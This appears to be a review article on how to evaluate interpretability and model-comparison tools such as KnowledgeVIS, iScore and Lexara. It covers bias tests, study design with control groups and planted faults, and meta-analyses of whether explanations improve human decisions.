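The explanation about nouns and verbs doesn't fit the sentences very well. DistilBERT did well on "If you want to learn then you need a _", where the subject is a verb, and badly on "You could be sick because you are _", where the subject is an adjective. It is simpler to say that DistilBERT did worse when the missing word was an adjective. A user could test this with "A sick person needs a _", which keeps the adjective "sick" but has a noun missing, and "If you want to learn then you need to be _", which keeps the verb "learn" but has an adjective missing.

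The comparison also can't show much about small models in general. It included only one, DistilBERT, which differs from BERT in training as well as size because it was trained partly to reproduce BERT's outputs.

Predicting "pilot" and "wings" does not show that BERT understands flying, because a model that had only learned which words appear near "fly" would predict them too. The participant who found the models predicting that cows eat meat thought they were relying on this kind of word association: "It's just looking at the words." Coscia and Endert did not score either model against correct answers, although they based their sentences on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts with known answers.

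The evidence supports a narrower claim, that BERT's predictions depend more on the subject than DistilBERT's do in sentences about effects and reasons. This is still useful to someone choosing between the two models, and it is specific enough to test.

Sometimes neither model is better overall. Coscia and Endert also compared stereotypes in the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design but more training. BERT's predictions were worse on gender and sexual orientation, and RoBERTa's were worse on race and religion. A judgement about which model is less biased therefore has to specify which groups it covers.

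### Scores beside marked examples

A score is hard to judge without something to compare it with, so iScore's dashboard shows the user's summaries alongside the training summaries that experts had marked. It plots them by content and wording score, with the training summaries as faint blue dots and the user's in yellow. When the user revises a summary and scores it again, an arrow connects the old position to the new one. A table keeps the scores from every run, and clicking on a blue dot opens that summary.

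Coscia and colleagues give the experts' scores for three summaries of an article on sunbathing and cancer:

| Summary | Content | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied word for word | −1.05 | −1.12 |
| Copied, with the sentences shuffled | −0.29 | −1.12 |
| Original | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Suppose a user shuffles a copied summary and the model's content score rises from −1 to −0.3. The experts also gave the shuffled summary a much higher content score, so the rise may reflect their marking rather than an error by the model. The two copied summaries may differ in other ways too. If the school doesn't want students to gain anything by shuffling, it needs to change the experts' marking scheme, because retraining the model on the same marks won't help.

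The blue dots let people check a judgement that a score is fair, because that judgement becomes a claim that the summary is about as good as its neighbours. Anyone who can judge a summary can test this claim. For example, a teacher could rank the new summary and five of its neighbours without seeing the scores. If new summaries keep ranking last, the model's scores are too high.

This only works if the reference examples are suitable. The model learned from them, so it will probably match the experts better on these examples than on new summaries. It would be safer to use marked summaries that the model has never seen. The examples also cover 101 source texts, with about 46 summaries per text, so a score that is average overall may be very good for a difficult text. Finally, a summary's position shows only its score, so a nonsensical text could land in the middle of the cloud.

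A model that explains 79% of the variation in experts' marks, and is otherwise well calibrated, will produce scores with only about 89% of the marks' spread (the square root of 0.79). Outstanding summaries will therefore tend to look more ordinary than they are when their scores are compared with the experts' marks. Comparing them with the model's own scores for the marked examples solves this problem. iScore's engineers asked for a way to re-score those examples, and the dashboard allows it.

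### Averages that hide things

Even a well-measured average can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that a school tests two models on 1,000 summaries and counts how often each agrees with a teacher about whether the summary should pass (the figures are invented):

| Students | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 writing in their first language | 94% | 88% |
| 100 writing in a second language | 54% | 88% |
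| All 1,000 | 90% | 88% |

Model A performs better on average, but it does little better than chance for students writing in a second language. The school would find this out only if it thought to look at those students' results separately.

SUBPLEX, a tool that Chan, Yuan and colleagues presented in 2020, can help analysts find groups that nobody has thought of. It takes explanations of single predictions, which list how much each input contributed, and groups cases with similar explanations. An analyst might find a group of loan applicants whom the model refuses mainly because they recently moved house, and a loan officer could say whether that makes sense. The groups show how the model reaches its outputs but not how often it is right, so the analyst still needs correct answers for some cases in each group. Estimates from small groups are also rough. The 54% in the table has a margin of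 error of about 10 points, and an analyst who checks dozens of groups will find some that look bad by chance.

Other tools summarise how much a whole model uses each input. *Summarize with Caution*, a 2021 study from Microsoft, warns that these summaries can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a model adds 100 points to a patient's risk score for a rare condition that 2% of patients have, and 10 points for being over 60, which is true of half the patients. A tool might rank the two inputs by how far each patient's contribution is from the average contribution, averaged over all patients. Age then gets 5 points and the condition about 4, so age ranks first. If the tool uses the standard deviation instead, age still gets 5 but the condition gets 14, so the condition ranks first.

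Both rankings are correct. The first is closer to what matters for a typical patient, and the second gives more weight to the few patients whose scores change enormously. A doctor who sees only the label "most important inputs" can't tell which ranking is being shown, so the tool should include a description of the calculation in words. Showing the whole range of contributions would be better still, because the doctor would then see the 2% directly.

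### Comparing models with Lexara

Lexara is a toolkit for developers of software that draws charts from requests in ordinary language, such as "Show sales by region". In *LEXARA*, Palani and Setlur (2026) interviewed 22 developers of such software and observed 16 data analysts using it. The developers had been comparing models by hand, with spreadsheets and screenshots. They also found that a right-or-wrong mark didn't suit charts, which can be correct but badly chosen.

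Lexara gives partial credit by separately scoring parts of a chart such as its data, type, axes and filters, as well as the accompanying text. If a line chart would be best, an area chart gets 50 out of 100 for its type and a table gets 0. Users can open an overall score to see its parts, or view results by chart type or type of ambiguity. Each turn of a conversation has its own scores, so users can see where a model dropped an earlier filter and whether it later corrected the mistake.

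Because a model's answers can vary between runs, Lexara repeats each test three times by default and allows up to five. This is enough to detect a model that fails often, but it can miss one that fails occasionally. If a model fails a test 20% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all succeed and a 33% chance that five will.

The partial credit is a judgement about what matters, and an expert may disagree with it. In one of Palani and Setlur's examples, a chart that uses the shipping date instead of the order date gets 87 out of 100 for choosing nearly the right field. That seems fair for a chart of yearly sales, but someone studying delivery delays needs to tell the two dates apart and would have no use for the chart.

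Six of the developers used Lexara at work for two weeks and ran 38 experiments. They liked seeing the expected and actual charts side by side, and one switched models after comparing the specifications behind two charts. Lexara recommends a model at the end of each evaluation, but one developer rejected the recommendation because their own tally favoured another model. Another found that empty charts could get high scores. These disagreements are encouraging because they show that the developers could find reasons to doubt Lexara's scores and recommendations. However, there was no control condition and no independent measure of which model was best, so the study can't show whether the developers made better choices.

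Palani and Setlur also checked the scores against two people's ratings of 120 responses. The rank correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.82 for the text and from 0.68 to 0.79 for three of the main chart measures. Both raters had used Lexara and had practised with Palani and Setlur, who acknowledge that this could have increased the agreement.

Lexara's ranking of whole models correlated with the developers' preferences at 0.79 for charts and 0.74 for text. But the developers gave their preferences after looking at Lexara's scores for two weeks, which could easily have influenced them. Asking people to rank the models before they see any scores would avoid this and take a few minutes.

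### Do associations predict behaviour on the task?

Lexara tests models on tasks close to their actual use. A user of KnowledgeVIS instead has to infer from single words how a model will behave in a downstream task. For example, if BERT links nurses to women, the user has to judge whether software built on it will treat male nurses unfairly.

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard bias tests, which look at single-word outputs, predict bias in the longer texts people ask for. They applied the same measures to both and found no significant correlation. The model that the standard tests rated least biased was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased on the longer texts.

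In an early version of the study, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) used three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. They measured bias about gender and occupation in three ways:

- Neutrality is the average gap between the probabilities of male and female words after a phrase such as "accountant is", ignoring which is larger.
- Skew is the same average but keeps the direction, so male and female leanings cancel out.
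- Stereotype is how much better the model does at working out whom a pronoun refers to when the sentence fits the stereotype. An example is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", compared with the same sentence with "she".

Neutrality and skew can differ a lot for the same model. If a model made everyone in 20 occupations a man, including every plumber, and everyone in 20 others a woman, including every nurse, it would have the worst possible neutrality but no skew.

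For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English. Each Llama model wrote 30 texts per occupation for each task. Lum and colleagues counted a text as male or female according to most of its pronouns and then calculated the same three measures. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was the least biased of the three sizes on all the standard tests, but rarely on the realistic ones:

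| Measure | Realistic tasks where the 13-billion version was also least biased |
| --- | --- |
| Neutrality | English exercises |
| Skew | Bedtime stories |
| Stereotype | None |

That is two matches out of nine, when picking at random would give three on average. Nine comparisons that share the same models and texts are not much evidence. Even if the standard tests picked the right model half the time, about 9% of such studies would have two or fewer matches, and more would if the comparisons tend to go the same way. The result is a good reason not to assume the standard tests work, but it doesn't prove they are useless.

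The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so replacing a fill-in-the-blank test with a more realistic one may not help unless it tests the task the model will be used for. For example, a publisher of children's stories learns little from testing a model on English exercises.

Other researchers have found more of a connection. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies may have missed the transfer of bias because they used different measures before and after adapting a model to a task. With the same measures on both sides, it reports that biases in the original model can carry over. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews the mixed evidence. Some studies found weak or negligible correlations after fine-tuning (further training for a task), while others found stronger ones when people adapted the model only by writing instructions, or when it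 did tasks such as summarising. The method of adaptation could plausibly explain some of this difference, since further training changes the model and instructions don't. But it doesn't fully explain it, because Lum and colleagues also used instructions and the same formulas on both sides.

The more recent *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measures what models associate with a surname separately from how the surname affects their decisions. It uses Chilean surnames, some typical of the upper class. Eight models divided 100 points among possible backgrounds for a person, such as more and less prestigious universities. They also scored applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, in versions that were identical except for the name.

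Seven of the eight models clearly linked upper-class surnames to higher status than common ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave them 62 more points on average. Yet its scores for applicants hardly depended on the type of surname. The same was true of four other models, whose effects were reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the remaining three models were less precise but showed no consistent advantage for upper-class names.

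Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the estimate is nearly uninformative. A correlation is also hard to detect when almost no model shows an effect on decisions. The Gemini result is much better evidence because it directly shows that a strong association can exist without a noticeable effect on these decisions.

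It still isn't safe to ignore associations. The applications contained plenty of relevant evidence, and a name might matter more when a model has little other information. Qwen 3.7 Max also gave applicants lower scores when it saw any surname, whether upper-class, common or rare, than when it saw none. An expert who had tested only for links between surnames and class would have had no reason to look for this effect.

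Testing outputs instead of associations doesn't settle which model to choose either. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tools for measuring bias in the outputs of ten leading models. The tools detect bias but rank the models differently. So a probe is a good way to find something worth testing, but the test has to use the task the model will do.

### Turning a verdict into a test

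As with an association, an analyst can state the verdict as a prediction and test it on fresh cases, but these must come from the real task and have correct answers. Suppose that a medical library wants a model to sort research questions by whether the published evidence supports a treatment. After an afternoon with KnowledgeVIS, a librarian thinks that PubMedBERT would do this better than SciBERT. The next steps are as follows:

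1. Write down the prediction, including the task, the kind of cases, the measure and the margin. Here it might be that PubMedBERT, once adapted to the task, will be right more often than SciBERT, and at least 75% of the time.
2. Name the cases where the model might do badly. If the probes suggested that PubMedBERT reacts too strongly to the word "long", questions about long treatments should be a separate group.
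3. Collect new questions from the library's real requests, with enough in each group. Leave out any that either model saw in training.
4. Have experts label them without seeing the models' answers. Two experts should label some of the same questions, because a model can't be expected to agree with experts more than they agree with each other.
5. Run both models exactly as the library would use them, and compare the results with the prediction, overall and for each group.

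Suppose PubMedBERT and SciBERT answer the same 400 questions. Both are right on 280, both are wrong on 50, only PubMedBERT is right on 45, and only SciBERT is right on 25, so their accuracies are 81% and 76%. Only the 70 questions that just one model got right help us tell which is better. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 25 would happen about 2% of the time, so PubMedBERT probably is better. But the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 4 points, so the advantage could be very small, and the library might reasonably choose SciBERT if it is easier to run.

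The standard for "good enough" should depend on the worst mistakes as well as average performance. If the library's main worry is that the model will report support for a harmful treatment, it should count those errors separately. Finding none in 300 relevant questions would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%, and the library would have to decide whether 1% is acceptable.

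## Designing a study that can show improvement

The librarian's test checks a verdict about two models. It can't show whether KnowledgeVIS helped, because the librarian might have reached the same verdict with a spreadsheet. To show that a tool improves people's judgement, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't, on questions with known answers. The evaluations of KnowledgeVIS and iScore included neither a comparison group nor questions with known answers, though they produced other useful evidence.

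### Six researchers try KnowledgeVIS

Coscia and Endert began by using the tool themselves. They combined 15 sentences with 114 subjects to make 289 prompts about medicine, stereotypes and general knowledge, and used them to compare PubMedBERT with SciBERT and BERT with DistilBERT. These demonstrations show that people who know the tool very well can find interesting patterns with it, but not how often anyone else would or how many prompts revealed nothing interesting. The medical sentences also came from questions with known answers (yes, no or maybe), so Coscia and Endert could have counted how often each model's predictions matched those answers.

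They then recruited six academic NLP researchers and engineers, whose work included linguistics, the learning sciences and medical data. All six had trained or adapted models of this type. The participants watched a short demonstration and explored the tool freely, with an interview before and after. Besides the probes about durians and meat-eating cows, one participant swapped phrases such as "hospital patients" in the medical example and concluded that SciBERT was more consistent and accurate than PubMedBERT, which was surprising because the questions came from PubMed. The same participant suggested testing models trained on physics lectures with "Force equals mass times _".

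The sessions show that researchers can learn the tool quickly and use it to ask questions they care about, but not whether their conclusions were right. One participant decided that negative associations were rare in the medical example, where Coscia and Endert had found "expensive", "dangerous" and "bad". Both could be true, but nobody defined "rare" or counted the negative associations. The participant who worried that the scatter plot made spurious patterns stand out had noticed the same problem, since free exploration records which patterns people see but not which are real. The study's participants also all came from language technology, and without a control condition it can't show that the tool works better than a plain list of predictions.

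### A month with iScore

Coscia and colleagues gave iScore to three learning engineers for a month, and one of them used it to improve a model. The scoring models are Longformers, which save computation on long texts by letting most tokens attend only to their neighbours. Tokens with global attention exchange information with every other token. By default, only the marker token from which the model computes the score has global attention.

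The engineer noticed in the attention view that the weights in the last layers were high only near the token he had selected, although he had expected tokens in the source text to draw on the whole summary. As he dragged the slider, the window of attention moved across the text, and he realised that only one token had global attention. He gave global attention to the whole summary and retrained the content model. Its r², the share of the variation in experts' marks that it explains, rose from 0.79 to 0.82, which reduced the unexplained share by a seventh.

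This is better evidence than an interview because it ends in a measurable change. It also avoids the dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's outputs, since the engineer used them to learn how the model was set up rather than why it gave a particular score. But the setting was a default, so he might have found it just as quickly in the software's documentation. Retraining a model from a different random starting point can also change its score, and Coscia and colleagues report only one figure for each version, so we can't tell how much of the 0.03 came from the new setting.

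In interviews, all three engineers named the perturbation view as the most useful feature for inspiring trust. They had more complaints about the attention view. One saw constant noise in it and didn't know what was significant, and they suggested adding statistical tests. Yet the only measured improvement came from the attention view. One case can't show which view is more useful in general, and the perturbation view may have prevented mistakes that nobody measured. But this case does suggest that designers shouldn't decide which features to keep just by asking users what they trust.

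The interviews had a more basic problem. The engineers had helped design iScore and belonged to the team that wrote the paper. One question was "How did iScore improve your understanding of LLM performance?", which assumes that it did. It would have been more neutral to ask what, if anything, they had done differently because of the tool.

### The case for open-ended studies

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning. Most of the tools were meant to concretely improve a model or its training, but more often than not the researchers did not test directly for improvement. Often the same few experts helped with both design and evaluation, and only five papers involved both machine learning experts and domain experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche,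 2025) found that only 12 of 41 studies tested the system with the domain experts it was meant for. The others recruited crowd workers or data analysts.

Still, open-ended studies can find things that a fixed task would miss. Nobody could have asked the iScore engineers to find the missing global attention, because nobody on the team had noticed it was missing. A participant came up with the question about cows and wolves, which a researcher writing a quiz about BERT might never have thought of. The designers of a new tool may not know what people will use it for.

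A team can do both kinds of study. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) built a tool for checking the explanations that models give for their answers to questions about images. They treated it as a technology probe to learn where interactive charts help and where they don't, but they also had 16 AI researchers and practitioners use both the tool and a spreadsheet-style interface without the charts. Participants identified more examples with potential issues with the tool, though some preferred the spreadsheet for looking closely at one example. The control makes this study much more informative than interviews alone, but the additional potential issues could include false alarms as well as real faults.

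### A study with known answers

Suppose that a school district wants to know whether iScore would help writing teachers decide which scoring models are fit for students. (The team built iScore for engineers, so this is a real question.) The study could go like this:

1. Each participant examines ten models, accepts or rejects each one, and names the fault in any model they reject.
2. Five of the models have a fault that the researchers put there on purpose. The other five don't.
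3. Half of the participants use iScore. The other half use a plain interface with the same models and summaries.
4. Both halves include teachers and people who have never taught.
5. The researchers record correct findings, false findings, time and confidence.
6. They check every finding on summaries that nobody saw during the session.

The researchers could plant a fault by retraining a model on altered marks, then confirm the effect on several hundred summaries. Someone who didn't design the tool should choose the faults, because a designer will tend to pick ones that the tool displays well. Some faults should be visible to anyone, such as rewarding length. Others should take knowledge of teaching or of the source text to notice, such as giving full marks to a summary that reverses the main argument.

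Orgad and colleagues cite a precedent from image recognition, a competition in which people used interpretability tools to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detection rate was 49%, which can serve as a benchmark for other tools. However, planted faults may be cruder than natural ones. The original iScore content model would be a good natural case for a study of engineers, because its weakness and the remedy are now known. Researchers could give the model to engineers who have never seen it and compare how many find the attention setting with iScore and how many find it with their usual software.

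Models also have faults that nobody planted. If a teacher reports one, the researchers should test it before they count it as false.

The control group needs the same access to the models, training and time as the group using iScore. They could have a spreadsheet of scores and a box for entering new summaries. If they couldn't try out the models at all, the study would show only that examining a model is better than not examining it. To test one feature, such as masking sentences, the control group should use iScore without that feature.

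### Testing whether expertise matters

A tool could help everyone equally without drawing on anyone's knowledge of their subject. The claim that it lets experts apply what they know implies that they should gain more from it than other people do:

extra benefit for experts = (experts with the tool − experts without it) − (others with the tool − others without it)

For example, suppose teachers make 6 correct decisions out of 10 with the plain interface and 8 with iScore, while other people improve from 5.5 to 6. The extra benefit for teachers is 1.5 decisions. It should be largest for faults that require knowledge of teaching to spot. If it is just as large for a fault that doesn't, such as rewarding length, the teachers may simply have been more motivated.

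This comparison needs a lot of people. If scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.5, the study needs about 32 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 1.5 decisions at the 5% level. It needs about 128, half of them teachers, to detect an *extra* benefit of 1.5 for teachers. Recruiting that many experts may be possible with teachers but not with heart surgeons. If everyone uses both interfaces on different models, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, fewer people are needed because this removes much of the variation between people. But someone who learns about a type of fault in iScore will then look for it in the spreadsheet, so the order of the interfaces should be random.

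Ziadeh and Knoche recommend reporting each participant's knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis separately. They prefer facts such as qualifications, role and years of experience to self-ratings. They also want studies to use realistic tasks, because people with no stake in a decision may put in little effort. Researchers should also report how many cases were clear and how many were borderline, they say, because people may ignore explanations when a case is obvious.

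### What to measure

A teacher who rejects all ten models will find all five faulty ones, so the study must also count false alarms. These matter in practice, since most of the patterns that students reported in Zgraggen's experiment were false. Asking participants to name the fault helps separate knowledge from luck, because someone could reject a faulty model for an unrelated reason.

Task time is worth recording, but a tight limit can leave too little data to measure accuracy well. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), participants judged warnings about possible security flaws in code, in two blocks of five warnings with up to 15 minutes per block. Only one person finished all ten warnings, and the researchers recorded 124 of 240 possible decisions, so some people's accuracy in a block depended on a single decision. A small pilot would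 show how long people need.

Participants should also state how sure they are of each decision, as a probability. A simple way to score this is

penalty = (stated probability of a fault − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the model is faulty and 0 if it isn't. Someone who puts the probability at 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the model is faulty and 0.81 if it is sound. With this rule, people get the lowest expected penalty by stating what they really believe. If a tool makes people more confident but no more accurate, it will probably do harm, because they will check less.

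The last step is to test the findings outside the session. A fault named by a teacher implies a prediction about how the model will score other summaries, which the researchers can test. If participants suggest repairs, the researchers should train the model several times with and without each change, then compare the scores on new summaries. For iScore, five training runs with each attention setting would show whether a gain of 0.03 is larger than the usual variation between runs.

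After the fixed task, participants could spend half an hour exploring freely. This takes little extra effort and may reveal faults worth planting in the next study.

### How much a tool could help

Suppose iScore raises teachers' accuracy by 6 percentage points. Whether that is a lot depends on the best accuracy anyone could have achieved. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to work this out. It treats an explanation as information for a decision and measures the explanation's value by how much it improves decisions.

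Each decision has a true state *s* (the model is faulty or sound), an action *a* (reject or accept) and a payoff *u(a, s)*. The calculation uses an imaginary ideal reasoner, who knows how often each kind of evidence goes with each state and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The quantities are:

- R₀ is the ideal reasoner's average payoff when they know only how common each state is.
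- Rₓ is their average payoff when they also see the evidence *x* for each case.
- R_H is their average payoff when, instead of the evidence, they see the decisions that real people made without the explanation.
- B₀ and B₁ are the average payoffs of real people without and with the explanation.

Guo and colleagues then define three values:

theoretic value = Rₓ − R₀

human-complementary value = Rₓ − R_H

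behavioural value = B₁ − B₀

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from examining individual cases. If it is close to zero, no explanation can help much, and the study has little point. The human-complementary value is the part of the possible gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is what an experiment measures. Researchers can estimate the first two before they show the explanation to anyone.

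In one example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds a disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient and 0.5 for no biopsy. The expected payoff of a biopsy is therefore the probability of disease, and the ideal reasoner does one only if that probability is above 0.5.

Guo and colleagues estimated the values for heart problems from hospital records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R₀, so there was room for an explanation to help. They had no record of doctors making this decision, so they simulated it by applying a rule to radiologists' reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which means the simulated decisions gave the ideal reasoner little information beyond how common the disease was. There is no estimate of the behavioural value because no real doctors made decisions with the explanations.

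The payoffs in this example are questionable. Doing no biopsy earns 0.5 whether the patient is healthy or seriously ill, and most doctors would surely consider missing a disease much worse than not doing a biopsy on a healthy patient. Different payoffs could change all three values. If the right payoffs are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of them and reporting the worst case.

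### Why explanations help people but not ideal reasoners

The list of values has no separate term for the content of the explanation. The reason is that a program usually computes an explanation *z* from the input *x* and the model's prediction *ŷ*. It can rearrange or summarise what is in them, but it can't add anything about the case. An ideal reasoner could do the same computation, so

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

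KnowledgeVIS computes its semantic clusters from the predicted words, so a reader with perfect knowledge of English and unlimited patience would learn nothing new from the clusters. Likewise, the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has all the information available to the model.

Guo and colleagues describe people who perceive the evidence imprecisely, such as a user who skims 2,000 predictions and overlooks the dangerous one. An explanation can make the important part easier to find. Others know the probabilities but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation can help them judge whether to follow the model by showing whether its reasons fit what they know.

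Someone who knows nothing about the subject has no basis for judging the model's reasons. An explanation can help that person only if it gives the answer more directly, for instance by stating how likely the prediction is to be right. This is a good theoretical reason to expect interpretability tools to work better for experts than for novices. But experts may need the help less, so we still need an experiment to find out.

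Experts may also know things that are not in the data. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, even if the model has only the X-ray. Rₓ is then no longer an upper limit, because the doctor could beat an ideal reasoner who sees only the X-ray. To check for this, Guo and colleagues give the ideal reasoner both the model's inputs and the decisions the experts made without the explanation. If adding the decisions improves the ideal reasoner's result, the experts must know something that is not in the inputs, and the higher figure becomes the new limit.

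This correction is approximate because it detects only knowledge that experts already act on. A tool for domain experts is supposed to remind them of knowledge they would not otherwise use. For example, a cardiologist might remember a drug interaction only after seeing a cluster of drug names. The true limit could therefore be even higher.

### The three values in numbers

Suppose researchers have 100 scoring models and have planted a fault in 40 of them that makes the models reward copied sentences if the student shuffles them. A correct decision to accept or reject a model scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Someone who knows only that 60 of the models are sound should accept all 100, for an average score of 0.60, so R₀ is 0.60.

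The evidence is how much the score of a copied summary rises after shuffling:

| Rise in score | Models | Faulty models | Best decision | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 36 | 33 | Reject | 33 |
| Small | 14 | 4 | Accept | 10 |
| None | 50 | 3 | Accept | 47 |

The ideal reasoner gets 90 out of 100 right, so Rₓ is 0.90 and the theoretic value is 0.30.

Now suppose teachers with a plain interface reject 50 models, of which 30 are faulty, and accept 50, of which 40 are sound. They are right 70 times. An ideal reasoner who saw only these decisions couldn't do better than follow them, so R_H is 0.70 and the human-complementary value is 0.20. If a similar group of teachers using iScore is right 76 times, the behavioural value is 0.06.

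The tool has therefore produced 30% of the improvement still available to the teachers. The evidence is good enough for much better decisions, so the designers should work on the display or the training. If Rₓ had been 0.77, the same gain of 0.06 would have been nearly all that was possible, and the designers would need to provide better evidence, such as more test summaries.

The teachers may also know something that the rise in score doesn't show. For example, the paragraphs of one source text might work in any order, which would make a small rise harmless. Suppose that, even without iScore, the teachers rejected the four faulty models in the "small" row and accepted the ten sound ones, and that their other decisions added nothing to the evidence. An ideal reasoner with the evidence and the teachers' decisions would get 94 right. The limit is then 0.94, which leaves 0.24 of room for improvement.

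If the teachers without iScore had been right only 50 times, they would have been right more often by accepting every model without looking. A tool could then produce a large gain just by making them less suspicious. To avoid mistaking such a gain for insight, researchers should tell all participants how common faults are.

Real evidence is harder to handle than three categories, because each model may produce a unique set of scores. An ideal reasoner who has seen the answers could then match each set to its answer and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar evidence and checking the result on cases they set aside. Participants in the study should then see the same grouped evidence, because the original detail might let them exceed the estimated limit. The estimate also requires perhaps hundreds of models, far more than one teacher can judge. Producing that many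 is feasible with small scoring models but expensive with large ones.

Guo and colleagues also tried the method on a planted fault. They trained two text generators, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human judges and had to decide whether a text came from the toxic generator. As an explanation, it received descriptions of up to five features active inside the generator. Three descriptions contained nearly all the useful information, but Qwen left most of it unused, and its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three descriptions and 4 points with five. Using a language model as the judge is an inexpensive way to try out a study before recruiting people, but it can't show what teachers or doctors would do.

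### From findings to actions

A correct finding is of little use if nobody acts on it. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not have made otherwise, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. Retraining iScore's content model does well by this standard because it was a specific action with a measured result. But without a control condition, nobody knows whether the engineer would have done it anyway. KnowledgeVIS led to suggestions for new training data, including more varied grammar and more examples of rare words such as "durian". These suggestions are also fairly specific, but Coscia and Endert did not test whether following them would improve a model.

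For tools that help people use a model's outputs, Orgad and colleagues propose three criteria, which the study of teachers could test as follows:

| Criterion | Meaning | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task enhancement | People do the actual task better | Compare correct decisions with iScore and with the plain interface |
| Understandability | People can relate the explanation to concepts they already use | Have teachers describe a fault in their own words, and see whether other teachers can use the description to predict new scores |
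| Reliability | The explanation stays much the same after changes that shouldn't matter | Add a space to a summary or retrain the model from a new random start, and see whether teachers reach the same decision |

Understandability can conflict with accuracy. Orgad and colleagues mention benchmarks that check whether explanations match established expert concepts, such as the scores doctors use for organ failure. An explanation that correctly shows a model relying on something bizarre would do badly on such a benchmark, even though a doctor needs to know that the model relies on it. The test in the table therefore depends on predicting new scores, not on whether the teachers find the explanation sensible.

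Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simpler alternatives, not just with each other. For the school district, this could be a script that shuffles, lengthens and contradicts 300 summaries and prints the average change in score on one page. The study could include a third group of teachers who receive only this page. This would require 50% more participants, but if the third group does as well as the teachers with iScore, the district can use the script instead.

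## What controlled studies have found

Researchers have used controlled studies to test whether explanations help people decide individual cases, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and whether interpretability tools help analysts find out what is wrong with a model. Most of the controlled evidence is about individual cases, whereas KnowledgeVIS and iScore are mainly for learning about models.

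An explanation could easily help one user more than another. Suppose it shows that a model for reading chest X-rays relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. This gives a doctor little help in diagnosing the patient, but an analyst learns from it that the model may fail at other hospitals.

### Individual decisions

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. (XAI stands for "explainable AI".) The participants made decisions that had right and wrong answers, and some of them saw a model's prediction with an explanation. Haag compared these people with others who had no help, and with others who saw only the prediction:

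| Prediction and explanation, compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| The prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Each effect is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is an accuracy gain of about 5 points, and an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

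A single study can easily miss an effect this small, so it is unsurprising that some studies report an improvement and others don't. A study would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.09 at the 5% level. When Haag removed five unusual estimates, most of the disagreement between estimates disappeared, and the average was 0.10.

The true effect may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomisation or dropping participants after the experiment. Compared with the prediction alone, explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

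The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average was 0.11 for explanations that show how much each input counted, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for explanations that show what would have changed the prediction.

Haag's meta-analysis excludes studies in which people had to guess what a model would predict, and studies in which people saw explanations only after deciding, to help them with later cases. It therefore shows how much explanations help with the current case, not how much people learn about a model.

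Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, used a stricter comparison, testing whether people working with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Their data came from 106 experiments in 74 papers and included 370 effect sizes, since one experiment can supply several. Guo and colleagues incorrectly describe the analysis as covering 370 studies.

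On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither difference depended significantly on whether the AI gave an explanation.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people identified 81% of bird images correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

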